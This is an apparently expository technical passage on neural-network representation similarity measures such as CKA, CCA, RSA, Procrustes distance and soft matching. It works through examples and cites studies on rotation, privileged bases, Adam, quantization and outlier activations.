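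Strong alignment does not guarantee a high CKA. The two ReLU networks with a CKA of 0.22 are strongly aligned, and neither has redundant units. The theorems determine which units a network must have, but ReLU units can still differ in scale, and networks that aren't minimal can also contain different numbers of copies of each unit. Linear regression adjusts for both differences, but CKA and RSA do not. The paper acknowledges this and combines its theory with the analysis by Theiss and colleagues. It splits the Gram matrix into a core from the units the function needs and a remainder from redundant ones, and notes that the remainder can dominate the raw score. It proposes converting networks to a standard form before computing RSA or CKA.

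The remaining disagreement is about how close real networks are to minimal. Theiss and colleagues object that model size tends to grow with task difficulty, so the set of possible solutions need not shrink. *Contravariance Theory* replies that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. As evidence, it cites that layers in image classifiers are modest in width relative to the variety of images, and that larger language models keep improving. This evidence is indirect, because a larger model can improve and still contain many redundant units. The paper acknowledges that measuring $m/d$ would require experiments such as pruning units or retraining with narrower layers. It also leaves open whether training favors the exceptional weights for which the backward theorem fails.

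## What is hidden when the choice of basis is ignored

If we rotate the layer $(3c, s)$ by 45 degrees, its two units become

$$u_1 = \frac{3c - s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{3c + s}{\sqrt2}.$$

Linear CKA, CCA and RSA with Euclidean distances all give the two versions a score of 1. Suppose a fixed readout uses only the second unit and outputs "square" if it is positive and "circle" if it is negative.

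| Input | Unit 2 before | Answer | Unit 2 after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | Square | 2.83 | Square |
| Red circle | −1 | Circle | 1.41 | Square |
| Blue square | 1 | Square | −1.41 | Circle |
| Blue circle | −1 | Circle | −2.83 | Circle |

Before the rotation, the reader identifies every shape correctly. Afterwards, it outputs "square" for every red picture and "circle" for every blue one, so its output depends only on color and its accuracy on shape drops to 50%.

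Adjusting the readers restores the output but not the roles of the units. In the rotated network, the color is $(u_1 + u_2)/(3\sqrt2)$ and the shape is $(u_2 - u_1)/\sqrt2$. Suppose a researcher sets the second unit to zero to find out what it does. In the original network, where that unit carries only the shape, this removes the shape and leaves the color unchanged. In the rotated network, where the unit carries both, the color output becomes $c/2 - s/6$, which still has the right sign, and the shape output becomes $(s - 3c)/2$, whose sign is always the opposite of the color's.

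A fixed reader fails after a rotation of the activations, even if no axis in the network is special, because the reader and the activations no longer use the same coordinates. A privileged basis is a stronger condition, which requires some step in the architecture or training to work on each axis separately. A rotation can then make a difference even when every reader is free to adapt.

### Operations that work on each axis separately

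The choice of basis matters most clearly for elementwise nonlinearities. As the previous section showed, the weights around a ReLU layer can be adjusted to cancel a reordering or positive rescaling of its units, but not a rotation that mixes them.

Sparsity, meaning that most activations are zero on any given input, also depends on the axes. Rotating the activation vector $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$. Its length is still 1, but it now has two nonzero entries, and the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. A training penalty on that sum therefore favors some bases over others, whereas a penalty on the sum of squares does not.

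Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so on the first step all weights with a nonzero gradient move by the same amount. For a gradient of $(3, 1)$, the step is proportional to $(1, 1)$. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is $(1.41, 2.83)$ and Adam's step is again proportional to $(1, 1)$, which is $(1.41, 0)$ in the original coordinates. Adam therefore moves both weights when run in the original basis but only the first when run in the rotated one, while plain gradient descent moves along $(3, 1)$ in either case. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, notes that reordering the axes or flipping their signs does not affect Adam's behavior, but rotations generally do.

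Low-precision rounding replaces each activation with the nearest point on a coarse grid aligned with the axes, so rotating the activations changes the numbers that are rounded.

### Soft matching of individual units

To find out whether trained networks share their axes, a researcher needs an index that ignores the order of the units but not rotation. For layers of equal width, one can search for the permutation that brings the two activation matrices closest together. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended this to layers of different widths. Let $x_i$ be the activations of unit $i$ in one layer, and $y_j$ those of unit $j$ in the other. Their distance is

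$$d(X, Y) = \sqrt{\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, \|x_i - y_j\|^2},$$

where $P$ is a $p_1 \times p_2$ table of nonnegative numbers whose rows each sum to $1/p_1$ and whose columns each sum to $1/p_2$. The problem comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest total cost. Each unit in the first layer is a warehouse with $1/p_1$ of the goods, each unit in the second needs $1/p_2$, and the cost of a shipment grows with the squared distance between the two units' activations. A unit may split its share among several partners. If the widths are equal, the cheapest plan is an ordinary one-to-one pairing.

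A related score is the maximum of $\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, x_i^\top y_j$ over $P$, with each unit's activations centered and scaled to length 1. For equal widths, this is the average correlation between paired units. In the example, the correlation is 0.95 between $3c$ and $u_1$ and 0.32 between $s$ and $u_2$, so the score between the original and rotated layers is 0.63. Between $(3c, s)$ and $(c, 3s)$ it is 1, because correlation does not depend on the scale of each unit. The score thus stays the same under exactly the reorderings and positive rescalings that the weights around a ReLU layer can cancel.

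Soft matching improves on methods that pair each unit with its best partner and average the correlations, which can make a very wide layer look similar to every other layer. Khosla and Williams construct two uncorrelated networks and a third that contains the units of both. Best-partner matching gives each of the first two a perfect score with the third, while soft matching gives 0.5. But soft matching also penalizes duplicates, because it gives every unit in a network equal weight and has to match all of that weight. In the earlier example that replaces the shape unit in $(c, s)$ with nine copies, soft matching gives 0.6, lower than CKA's 0.78.

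### Do trained networks share their axes?

Khosla and Williams distinguish two hypotheses about networks with different starting weights. The convergent basis hypothesis is that they develop similar individual units. The arbitrary basis hypothesis is that they develop similar geometry, but with axes rotated at random relative to one another. No rotation-invariant index can distinguish between these hypotheses.

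Many of the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, detect edges. A random rotation of the filters turns them into patterns with barely a trace of edges. CKA and CCA treat the two sets as equivalent, even though the difference is visible to the eye.

For deeper layers, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activations using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ of a random rotation $Q$, from no rotation at $\alpha = 0$ to the full rotation at $\alpha = 1$. The soft-matching score between two copies of the convolutional network ResNet20 fell steadily as $\alpha$ grew, in both early and late layers, whereas rotation should make no systematic difference if the original axes were arbitrary. The score also fell with $\alpha$ when the second network had a different architecture, VGG16, or had learned from a different set of images. The units of these networks therefore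 match better than chance, though far from perfectly. Khosla and Williams suggest that ReLU is the cause, since it acts along the axes.

The choice of index also affected the comparison of image classifiers with brain scans, which covered 1,000 images, four participants and three high-level visual pathways. Linear regression, which allows any mixing of the classifier's units, gave similar scores across classifiers and across pathways. Under soft matching, convolutional networks fitted the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than vision transformers did, and classifiers of all types fitted that pathway best. The units on the brain side are small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons, so the result concerns the axes of the scan and not the tuning of single cells.

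### When there are more features than neurons

Comparing unit by unit can also make two networks look different when they represent the same features, because they might distribute those features differently over their neurons. This can happen in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition works best when features are sparse, because features that rarely occur together can share neurons without much interference.

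In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) write the two layers as $ZA$ and $ZB$. The columns of $Z$ hold the features, which they assume are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ give the weight of each feature in each neuron. If each neuron in one network carries a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes $n$ features equally, even the best-matched pairs of neurons correlate at only $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.58 for three features.

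CKA stays the same when two arrangements of features differ only by a rotation, but other differences can lower it. When two neurons represent three such features in directions 120 degrees apart, rotating the whole arrangement by 45 degrees lowers the soft-matching score to 0.71 and leaves CKA at 1. In a second example, one network adds features 1 and 2 in one neuron and 3 and 4 in another, while a second network adds 2 and 3 in one neuron and 4 and 1 in another. No rotation relates these layers, and soft matching, CKA and mean CCA all fall to 0.5.

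Longon and colleagues checked that different arrangements arise in training. They generated data with 64 features, each active 10% of the time, and trained pairs of small networks to compress the features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and reconstruct them. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random seed. Across the features that both networks represented, almost every neuron's mix of features correlated at less than 0.5 with that of its best match in the other network.

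They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network, a second, small network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of mostly zero values (latents), each of which ideally stands for one feature. Comparing latents instead of neurons raised the soft-matching score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons. The score came close to 1 at 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all the features. It fell at 8 neurons, perhaps because the two networks had picked different features to represent.

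The results for full-sized image classifiers are mixed. Longon and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet50 and two of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 50,000 images. Using autoencoder latents instead of neurons raised the soft-matching score at both transformer layers and at a deep layer of ResNet50, but lowered it at a middle layer of ResNet50. One network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. Predicting latents from latents usually worked worse, which the researchers attributed to the combined errors of the two autoencoders. The true features of these classifiers are unknown, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may be constructing new representations instead of recovering hidden ones.

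### Special axes in the residual stream

Since the weights around a Transformer's residual stream can absorb a shared rotation, its individual coordinates should have no special role.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, which they defined as extreme. If features pointed in random directions, each would be spread thinly over all the coordinates, and such extremes would be rare.

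One test of whether a basis is arbitrary uses kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent Gaussian numbers, and so do those of a sum of such directions. If the basis is arbitrary, the coordinates of one activation vector should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the basis is arbitrary, since it can have other causes. In one trained model, kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation of the same activations it was almost exactly 3. CKA between the two versions would be 1, so it would not detect this difference.

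Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extreme values. The standard normalization step depends slightly on the axes, but replacing it with a version that doesn't left the extreme values in place. To test whether floating-point rounding errors were responsible, they rotated a finished model by multiplying every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by the appropriate rotation, and its loss barely changed. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the sublayers, so that the two used different bases. These models learned as well as the original, and kurtosis in the stream stayed near 3. When all sublayers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the sublayers' basis. Having ruled out the alternatives, the researchers provisionally attributed the extreme values to the Adam optimizer.

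Later experiments support them. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on children's stories. With Adam, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum, it stayed near 0, although that run took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Adam and SGD differ in more than their treatment of the axes, so this comparison alone can't isolate the cause. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) changes only the basis of Adam's scaling, by rotating the gradient, computing Adam's step in the rotated basis and rotating the step back. Models trained this way performed as well as before and had excess kurtosis close to 0, which suggests that the scaling itself causes the high kurtosis.

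The choice of basis can still affect learning. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space, but that some structured rotations preserve or even improve performance. Some bases evidently help Adam, even if the axes of the residual stream are not among them.

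### Identical functions that Adam drives apart

As the previous section explained, Kornblith and colleagues justified rotation invariance by showing that gradient descent learns the same thing from a rotated representation. Singh tested what happens with other optimizers. He took a small transformer for addition modulo 47, copied it, and multiplied the query and key weights of each attention head in the copy by the same random rotation. The rotations cancel, so both models compute the same function. CKA between their queries is 1. He then trained each pair of models on the same data in the same order.

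With Adam, the twins' outputs diverged at the first step, by about four orders of magnitude more than those of two control copies that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights, which don't depend on the choice of basis, differed by 56% of their size. The twins stayed as close as the control copies with SGD, and also with a modified Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights. The divergence therefore came from Adam's separate scale for each weight, not from adaptive step sizes as such.

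Singh also trained twins on text and averaged their weights. For the Adam twins, this raised the loss by 0.052 nats (a unit of prediction error), even after he had rotated one twin to match the other as closely as possible. Averaging the twins from rotation-respecting optimizers did not raise the loss. The increase appeared only in twins that separated at the very start of training, not in copies that first shared a short stretch of training or started from the published weights of GPT-2 small.

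Two networks with a CKA of 1 partway through training can still differ in what they will learn from further training. This difference doesn't matter if neither network will be trained further.

### Rounding to four bits

Companies often store language models at low precision to save memory and computation, a process called quantization. With symmetric 4-bit rounding, each number becomes a multiple of a step size between −7 and 7 steps, and the largest value sets the step. Take the activation vector $(21, 1, -1, 1)$. The step is 3, so the vector rounds to $(21, 0, 0, 0)$ and three of the four values are lost. Now multiply it by a Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value:

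$$(21, 1, -1, 1)\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix} = (11, 9, 11, 11).$$

The step is now $11/7$, and rounding changes only the 9, which becomes 9.43. Undoing the rotation then gives about $(21.2, 0.8, -0.8, 0.8)$, much closer to the original.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) applied this idea to whole language models. At full precision, the rotated model gives the same output as the original. With weights, activations and the key-value cache at 4 bits, the rotated LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks.

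Rotations that are interchangeable at full precision can lead to very different accuracy after rounding. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B. Before rounding, CKA between the residual streams of any two of the rotated models is 1. With 4-bit weights and activations, their average accuracy on reasoning tasks varied by up to 13 percentage points, and by up to 6 even among random Hadamard matrices. Optimizing the rotation directly brought the 4-bit model's accuracy to 64.0%, compared with 66.9% at full precision.

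*SignRot* (Gim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that even the signs of the rotated coordinates can matter. It studied the input to the last weight matrix of each feed-forward block. Because a nonlinearity comes just before this input, the preceding weights can't absorb a rotation, and the model has to compute the rotation each time it runs. In LLaMA-2 7B, one of the input's 11,008 values reached 1,510. A Hadamard rotation spreads such a value evenly across the coordinates but with mixed signs, so the rotated activations form two clusters, and the quantization grid points in the gap between them are wasted. *SignRot* flips the signs of some coordinates to merge the clusters, and uses a grid that need not be centered on zero.

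Their results show how much perplexity (lower is better) still depends on the rotation in larger and newer models. For LLaMA-3 70B, perplexity is 2.86 at 16 bits. At 4 bits it is 6.16 with QuaRot's random rotation, 5.88 when the signs are adjusted, and 4.93 with a learned rotation called DartQuant. The effect of adjusting the signs alone is uncertain, because the 70B comparison rests on a single run and, for the 8B model, the adjustment lowered average perplexity over ten runs only from 7.94 to 7.88. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity rises from 8.70 at 16 bits to 10.16 with QuaRot and 9.79 with the adjusted version, which also uses the different grid.

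Whether a rotation helps also depends on the number format. In MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, each block of 32 values shares one scale, which must be a power of two. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 69.3% with plain rounding to this format, 62.9% after a rotation of the whole layer, and 70.5% after separate rotations within each block. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) also reports that a whole-layer rotation hurt LLaMA-2 7B, raising its perplexity from 7.08 with plain rounding to 13.09. This is probably because an extreme value normally reduces precision only in its own block, but a whole-layer rotation spreads it to all the blocks.

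Evidence conflicts on whether rotation helps NVFP4, a format with smaller blocks and finer scales. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) found that rotation lowered average accuracy in eight of nine configurations. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found a statistically significant benefit when the rotation matched the block size and was followed by a specialized rounding method.

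This doesn't imply that the rotated models computed anything differently before rounding. Rounding is an elementwise operation added later, and CKA on the full-precision activations can't predict how much it will degrade a model's performance.

### Features as directions

Many interpretability researchers now regard features as directions in activation space and attach no special importance to single neurons. Longon and colleagues attribute much of this shift to the success of sparse autoencoders at extracting interpretable features. On this view, ignoring a rotation hides nothing of interest. If a layer is $X = ZA$, with features $Z$ and directions $A$, the rotated layer $XQ = Z(AQ)$ has the same features in rotated directions.

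An exact recovery method can provably find the features from the activations, up to their order and signs, if few features are active on any input and the mixing matrix satisfies a condition that keeps sparse combinations distinguishable. The method relies on the features' sparsity and doesn't need the neurons' axes. Real sparse autoencoders fall short of exact recovery, and Longon and colleagues list inconsistent features among the autoencoders' known problems.

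Ignoring the choice of basis is reasonable for the residual stream of a finished model at full precision. Elhage and colleagues rotated the whole stream with almost no effect on the loss, and trained equally good models with a different random rotation at every read and write. Adam makes some coordinates of an ordinary stream stand out, but the model evidently doesn't need this to perform well. The queries and keys of an attention head are similar, unless the model rotates them by position. For these activations, a rotation-invariant index discards little information about what the finished model computes, as long as the comparison accounts for the single rotation that all layers must share.

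Rotation invariance fits the hidden layer of a ReLU network less well. In the purple-square example of the previous section, the original network applied a threshold to color and the rotated one did not, only because their units' axes lay in different directions. Even so, a ReLU neuron in superposition may take part in several unrelated features. Its axis then matters to the computation even though no single feature lies along it, so comparing neurons answers a different question about the layer than comparing features does.

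## What is hidden in the scale of particular directions

A rotation changes which units carry a feature but not the feature's share of the variance. Stretching the layer along one direction does change that share. CCA ignores stretching, so it misses changes in how much variance a direction has. CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so it can miss a complete change in what the low-variance directions contain.

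### A missing feature at a CKA of 0.99

The layers $X = (3c, s)$ and $Y = (3c, cs)$ have the same color unit, but the second unit of $Y$ holds the product of color and shape. This product is uncorrelated with shape, so no linear reader of $Y$ can do better than chance at telling squares from circles. The old shape reader $(0, 1)$ is right for red pictures and wrong for blue ones. A nonlinear reader could still recover the shape by multiplying the two features, because $c \cdot cs = s$.

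Writing $q$ for the column $cs$, the Gram matrices are $K = 9cc^\top + ss^\top$ and $L = 9cc^\top + qq^\top$. The matrices $cc^\top$, $ss^\top$ and $qq^\top$ are orthogonal to one another, and each has a squared norm of 16. Only the color terms overlap, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{81 \cdot 16}{(81 + 1) \cdot 16} = \frac{1296}{1312} \approx 0.99.$$

The score of 0.99 is below 1, so CKA is not invariant to this change, but a researcher would read it as a near-perfect match. If the color unit is $ac$ in both layers, CKA is $a^4/(a^4 + 1)$, which is 0.5 when the two units are equally large and 0.94 when the color unit is only twice as large as the shape unit.

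Mean CCA is 0.5, because the color correlates perfectly and the second units are uncorrelated. The RSA score depends on how the distances are compared. The squared distances between pictures are 4, 36 and 40 in both layers, but the pairs of pictures 36 apart in one layer are 40 apart in the other, and vice versa. This swap barely lowers the Pearson correlation, to 0.98, but it lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.5.

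### Why variance is not importance

CKA gives more weight to directions with higher variance, but these directions do not necessarily matter more to the rest of the network, because a linear readout can multiply a small signal by a large weight. If the activations have uncorrelated coordinates with variances $\lambda_i$, and a readout has weights $w_i$, the variance of its output is $\sum_i w_i^2 \lambda_i$, so the effect of each direction depends on both its variance and its squared weight. CKA uses $\lambda_i$ but not $w_i$, and CCA uses neither.

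In the layer $(3c, s)$, the readers $(1/3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ output color and shape at the same strength. Shape then accounts for half of the output variance but only 1/82 of the squared norm that CKA uses.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, investigated how much the variance a feature explains can differ from how much a trained network uses it. They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary inputs to output two independent features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and its final linear classifier read both from the same layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer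 and the hard one only about 5%. If each feature occupied a single direction, the hard one would contribute about a hundredth as much to CKA's squared norm as the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues intervened on the layer's activations and confirmed that the network used both features. Adding or subtracting the average difference between activations with and without a feature could flip the network's answer on that feature for every test input without affecting its answer on the other. Flipping the answer on the hard feature took a smaller change, as one would expect if the classifier gives that feature larger weights. When they kept only the layer's top two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

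Part of the gap arises because the network learns the easy feature first, and that feature's variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest arises because a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways, which leave different intermediate patterns in the layer. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of that feature's four inputs.

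This affects comparisons between networks. In an RSA with Euclidean distances, two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy ones. A network trained on an easy and a hard feature looked much like one trained on the easy feature alone, so the score barely reflected the hard feature. Results with cosine distance were similar.

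The bias toward simple features can reverse, depending on the architecture and training. Convolutional networks without skip connections gave the most variance to color, the easiest of three image features, but ResNets trained on the same images gave the most to shape, which was the slowest to learn. In the small networks, combining the Adam optimizer with moderate dropout (switching off random units during training) gave the hard feature slightly more variance than the easy one. A researcher therefore needs to know the bias's direction in a given network to correct for it.

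Similar gaps appear in language models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured how much variance lies along a direction that a probe uses to separate true statements from false ones. On five of nine tasks, that direction held about 1% of the variance or less, while the highest-variance direction orthogonal to it held between 28% and 43%. A change in how a model represents truth on those tasks could leave CKA almost unchanged.

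CCA would detect such a change, but it would give equal weight to noise in directions that no downstream computation uses. It also misses rescaling that matters. Murphy and colleagues point out that batch normalization is an invertible linear map that changes a network's behavior, and they question whether a similarity index should ignore it.

### Procrustes distance

A third measure falls between the two. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one layer to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures what remains. For centered layers of equal width, its square is

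$$d^2(X, Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, as in the CCA formula. Dividing each layer by its Frobenius norm first makes the distance insensitive to overall scale. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2, and $1 - d^2/2$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1.

| Index | $(3c, s)$ and $(3c, cs)$ | $(3c, s)$ and $(c, 3s)$ |
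|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mean CCA | 0.50 | 1 |

In the first pair, one layer lacks a feature that the other has, while in the second, both layers have both features at different sizes. Procrustes gives a less extreme score than CKA in both cases. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, explain why. When two layers vary along the same directions and differ only in their singular values, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between those values, whereas CKA multiplies the squares of the singular values, so the largest ones dominate. Procrustes weights a direction roughly by its variance, whereas CKA weights it by the variance squared. Procrustes is still invariant to rotation, so it can't detect differences that depend on the choice of axes.

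### Testing the indices against function

Ding and colleagues argued that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and not to other changes. They began with two simple tests on BERT, a 2018 language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 units.

Networks that differ only in the random seed for their starting weights make highly correlated predictions, so a good measure should place their corresponding layers close together. The first test compared every layer in five pairs of such BERT models. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network. CKA did much better, distinguishing the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes could distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

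In the second test, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on what was left to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two random seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
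|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time the loss of directions showed up in CKA, only about 23 of the 768 remained, and the probe's accuracy had fallen more than halfway to 50%.

Both tests rely on intuition about which differences matter, so the researchers also built a larger benchmark with 30,480 comparisons. For each set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For every other representation, they measured its distance from the reference and how much lower its accuracy was. If a measure tracks function, larger distances should go with larger losses in accuracy. The table gives the Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy loss, where 1 means that both rank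 the representations in the same order.

| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer (BERT) | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer (BERT) | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components (BERT) | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
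| Both training seeds (BERT medium) | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both training seeds (BERT medium) | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed and layer (ResNet-14) | Probe: 100 kinds of object | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Seed and layer (ResNet-14) | Probe: house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Seed (ResNet-14) | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

Projection-weighted CCA has no image results because the layers had more units than there were images. CKA ranked first when layers differed in depth, but it ranked last when they differed in deleted components. Procrustes was never far behind the better of the other two. It had the highest average on the language tasks, at 0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for projection-weighted CCA. These gaps are small, and the average depends on which tasks the benchmark includes.

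Probing accuracy is also an imperfect standard for the deletion test. Since principal components are uncorrelated, an ordinary least-squares probe gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. Small components can therefore get very large weights. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that unregularized probes favor directions that don't have the expected effect when a researcher intervenes on them. Some of the accuracy lost when the small components are deleted may therefore come from information that BERT doesn't use. The intervention by Lampinen and colleagues is stronger evidence on this point because it changed the network's own answers.

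### Out-of-distribution accuracy

The last rows for each kind of model avoid the problem with probes because they use the whole network's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. For the misleading sentence pairs, Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies did about equally well on ordinary test data. But on the misleading pairs, where the second sentence reuses words from the first without following from it, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

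The distances between these models came only from activations on ordinary sentences, but they correlated with the differences in accuracy on the misleading ones. Ordinary tests had missed these differences. Sensitivity to random seeds, which counted against projection-weighted CCA in the first test, is therefore sometimes an advantage.

CKA falls behind in the later layers. At layers 6 and 7, its correlation was about 0.65, slightly above those of Procrustes and projection-weighted CCA. At layer 12, the last layer, it was 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes, 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA and 0.61 for plain mean CCA. From layer 8 onward, projection-weighted CCA was significantly better than Procrustes, and Procrustes significantly better than CKA, in tests that resampled the models. Ding and colleagues suggest that CKA does poorly because it is insensitive to moderate-sized directions.

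When the models also differed in their original training, every measure did badly, with no correlation above 0.25 among either 100 smaller BERT models or 100 image classifiers. The researchers suggest this is because accuracy varied less in these sets, or because two sources of random variation are harder to account for at once. Reweighting directions therefore improves on CKA in some settings but does not give a general measure of function.

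### Moving a few inputs

CKA's dependence on large variance also leads to false alarms. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some inputs move in activation space and the others stay where they are. Let $X$ be a centered layer, let $S$ be the inputs that stay, and let $\rho$ be their fraction of the total. All other inputs move a distance $d$ in one direction. As $d$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the changed layer approaches

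$$\frac{\rho}{1 - \rho}\cdot \frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i\|^2}\cdot \sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $\bar x_S$ is the mean activation vector of the inputs that stay. $D$ is the participation ratio, an effective number of directions that equals 1 when a single direction holds all the variance and $p$ when all $p$ directions share it equally. The limit exists because, for large $d$, the Gram matrix of the changed layer depends almost entirely on which inputs moved and which stayed, so CKA measures only how much of the original geometry follows that split.

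Suppose both squares in the layer $(3c, s)$ move 18 units further along the shape axis. Their shape activation becomes 19, while that of the circles stays at $-1$. The sign of the second unit still separates squares from circles, and the color reader is unaffected. But the centered layer is now $(3c, 10s)$, and its CKA with the original is 0.20. As the distance grows, CKA approaches 0.11, while CCA remains 1. Davari and colleagues prove that such a move can always preserve a linear boundary between two groups of inputs and the margin on either side of it. A later layer is also unaffected if its weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement.

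The theorem also covers moving a single input, which after centering is equivalent to moving all the others in the opposite direction, so $\rho = 1/n$. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 100, the limit for a typical input is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs keep their positions relative to one another.

A test of this used a convolutional image classifier and its activations for 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output. Moving the activations of one class, without crossing the boundaries that separate the classes, quickly dropped CKA to 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both the original and moved activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image also drove CKA toward 0, but only at much larger distances. In a test on artificial data, CKA with an RBF kernel was just as sensitive as linear CKA,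 except when the kernel's bandwidth was so narrow that only close neighbors counted.

They then retrained the classifier to keep its outputs close to the original ones while bringing the table of CKA scores between all pairs of layers close to a target table of their choice. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also made the table resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with at least 85.3% accuracy. In the network with raised similarities, a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest, as the theorem would suggest, although the training objective did not include this.

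These experiments show that accuracy places few constraints on CKA, but not that the mechanism stayed the same. Retraining changed every layer and may have changed the intermediate steps too. The moved class is the clearest evidence of a false alarm, because the same readout works before and after the move. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on earlier work with CKA, since many applications may never encounter such changes. They advise particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown, as with many downloaded models.

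*POUR* (2025) proves that CKA between a layer and a slightly stretched copy stays close to 1. For example, CKA between $(c, s)$ and $(c, 1.1s)$ is 0.996. *POUR* counts this insensitivity as a strength because small differences in scale arise by chance in training.

### Outlier dimensions in language models

Outlying inputs occur naturally in language models. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every trained transformer researchers have examined has a handful of coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical activation. These massive activations appear at a single position in the text, usually the first, and hardly change from one text to another.

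CKA falls when only one of the two layers has an outlier, as in the theorem by Davari and colleagues, but rises when both layers have the same outlier. For example, a layer that contains only color and a layer that contains only shape have a CKA of 0. If each layer gains a second unit that is 10 for the red square and 0 for the other pictures, their CKA becomes 0.997. When the rows of the activation matrices are tokens, the first token of a text can have the same effect as the red square in any pair of models.

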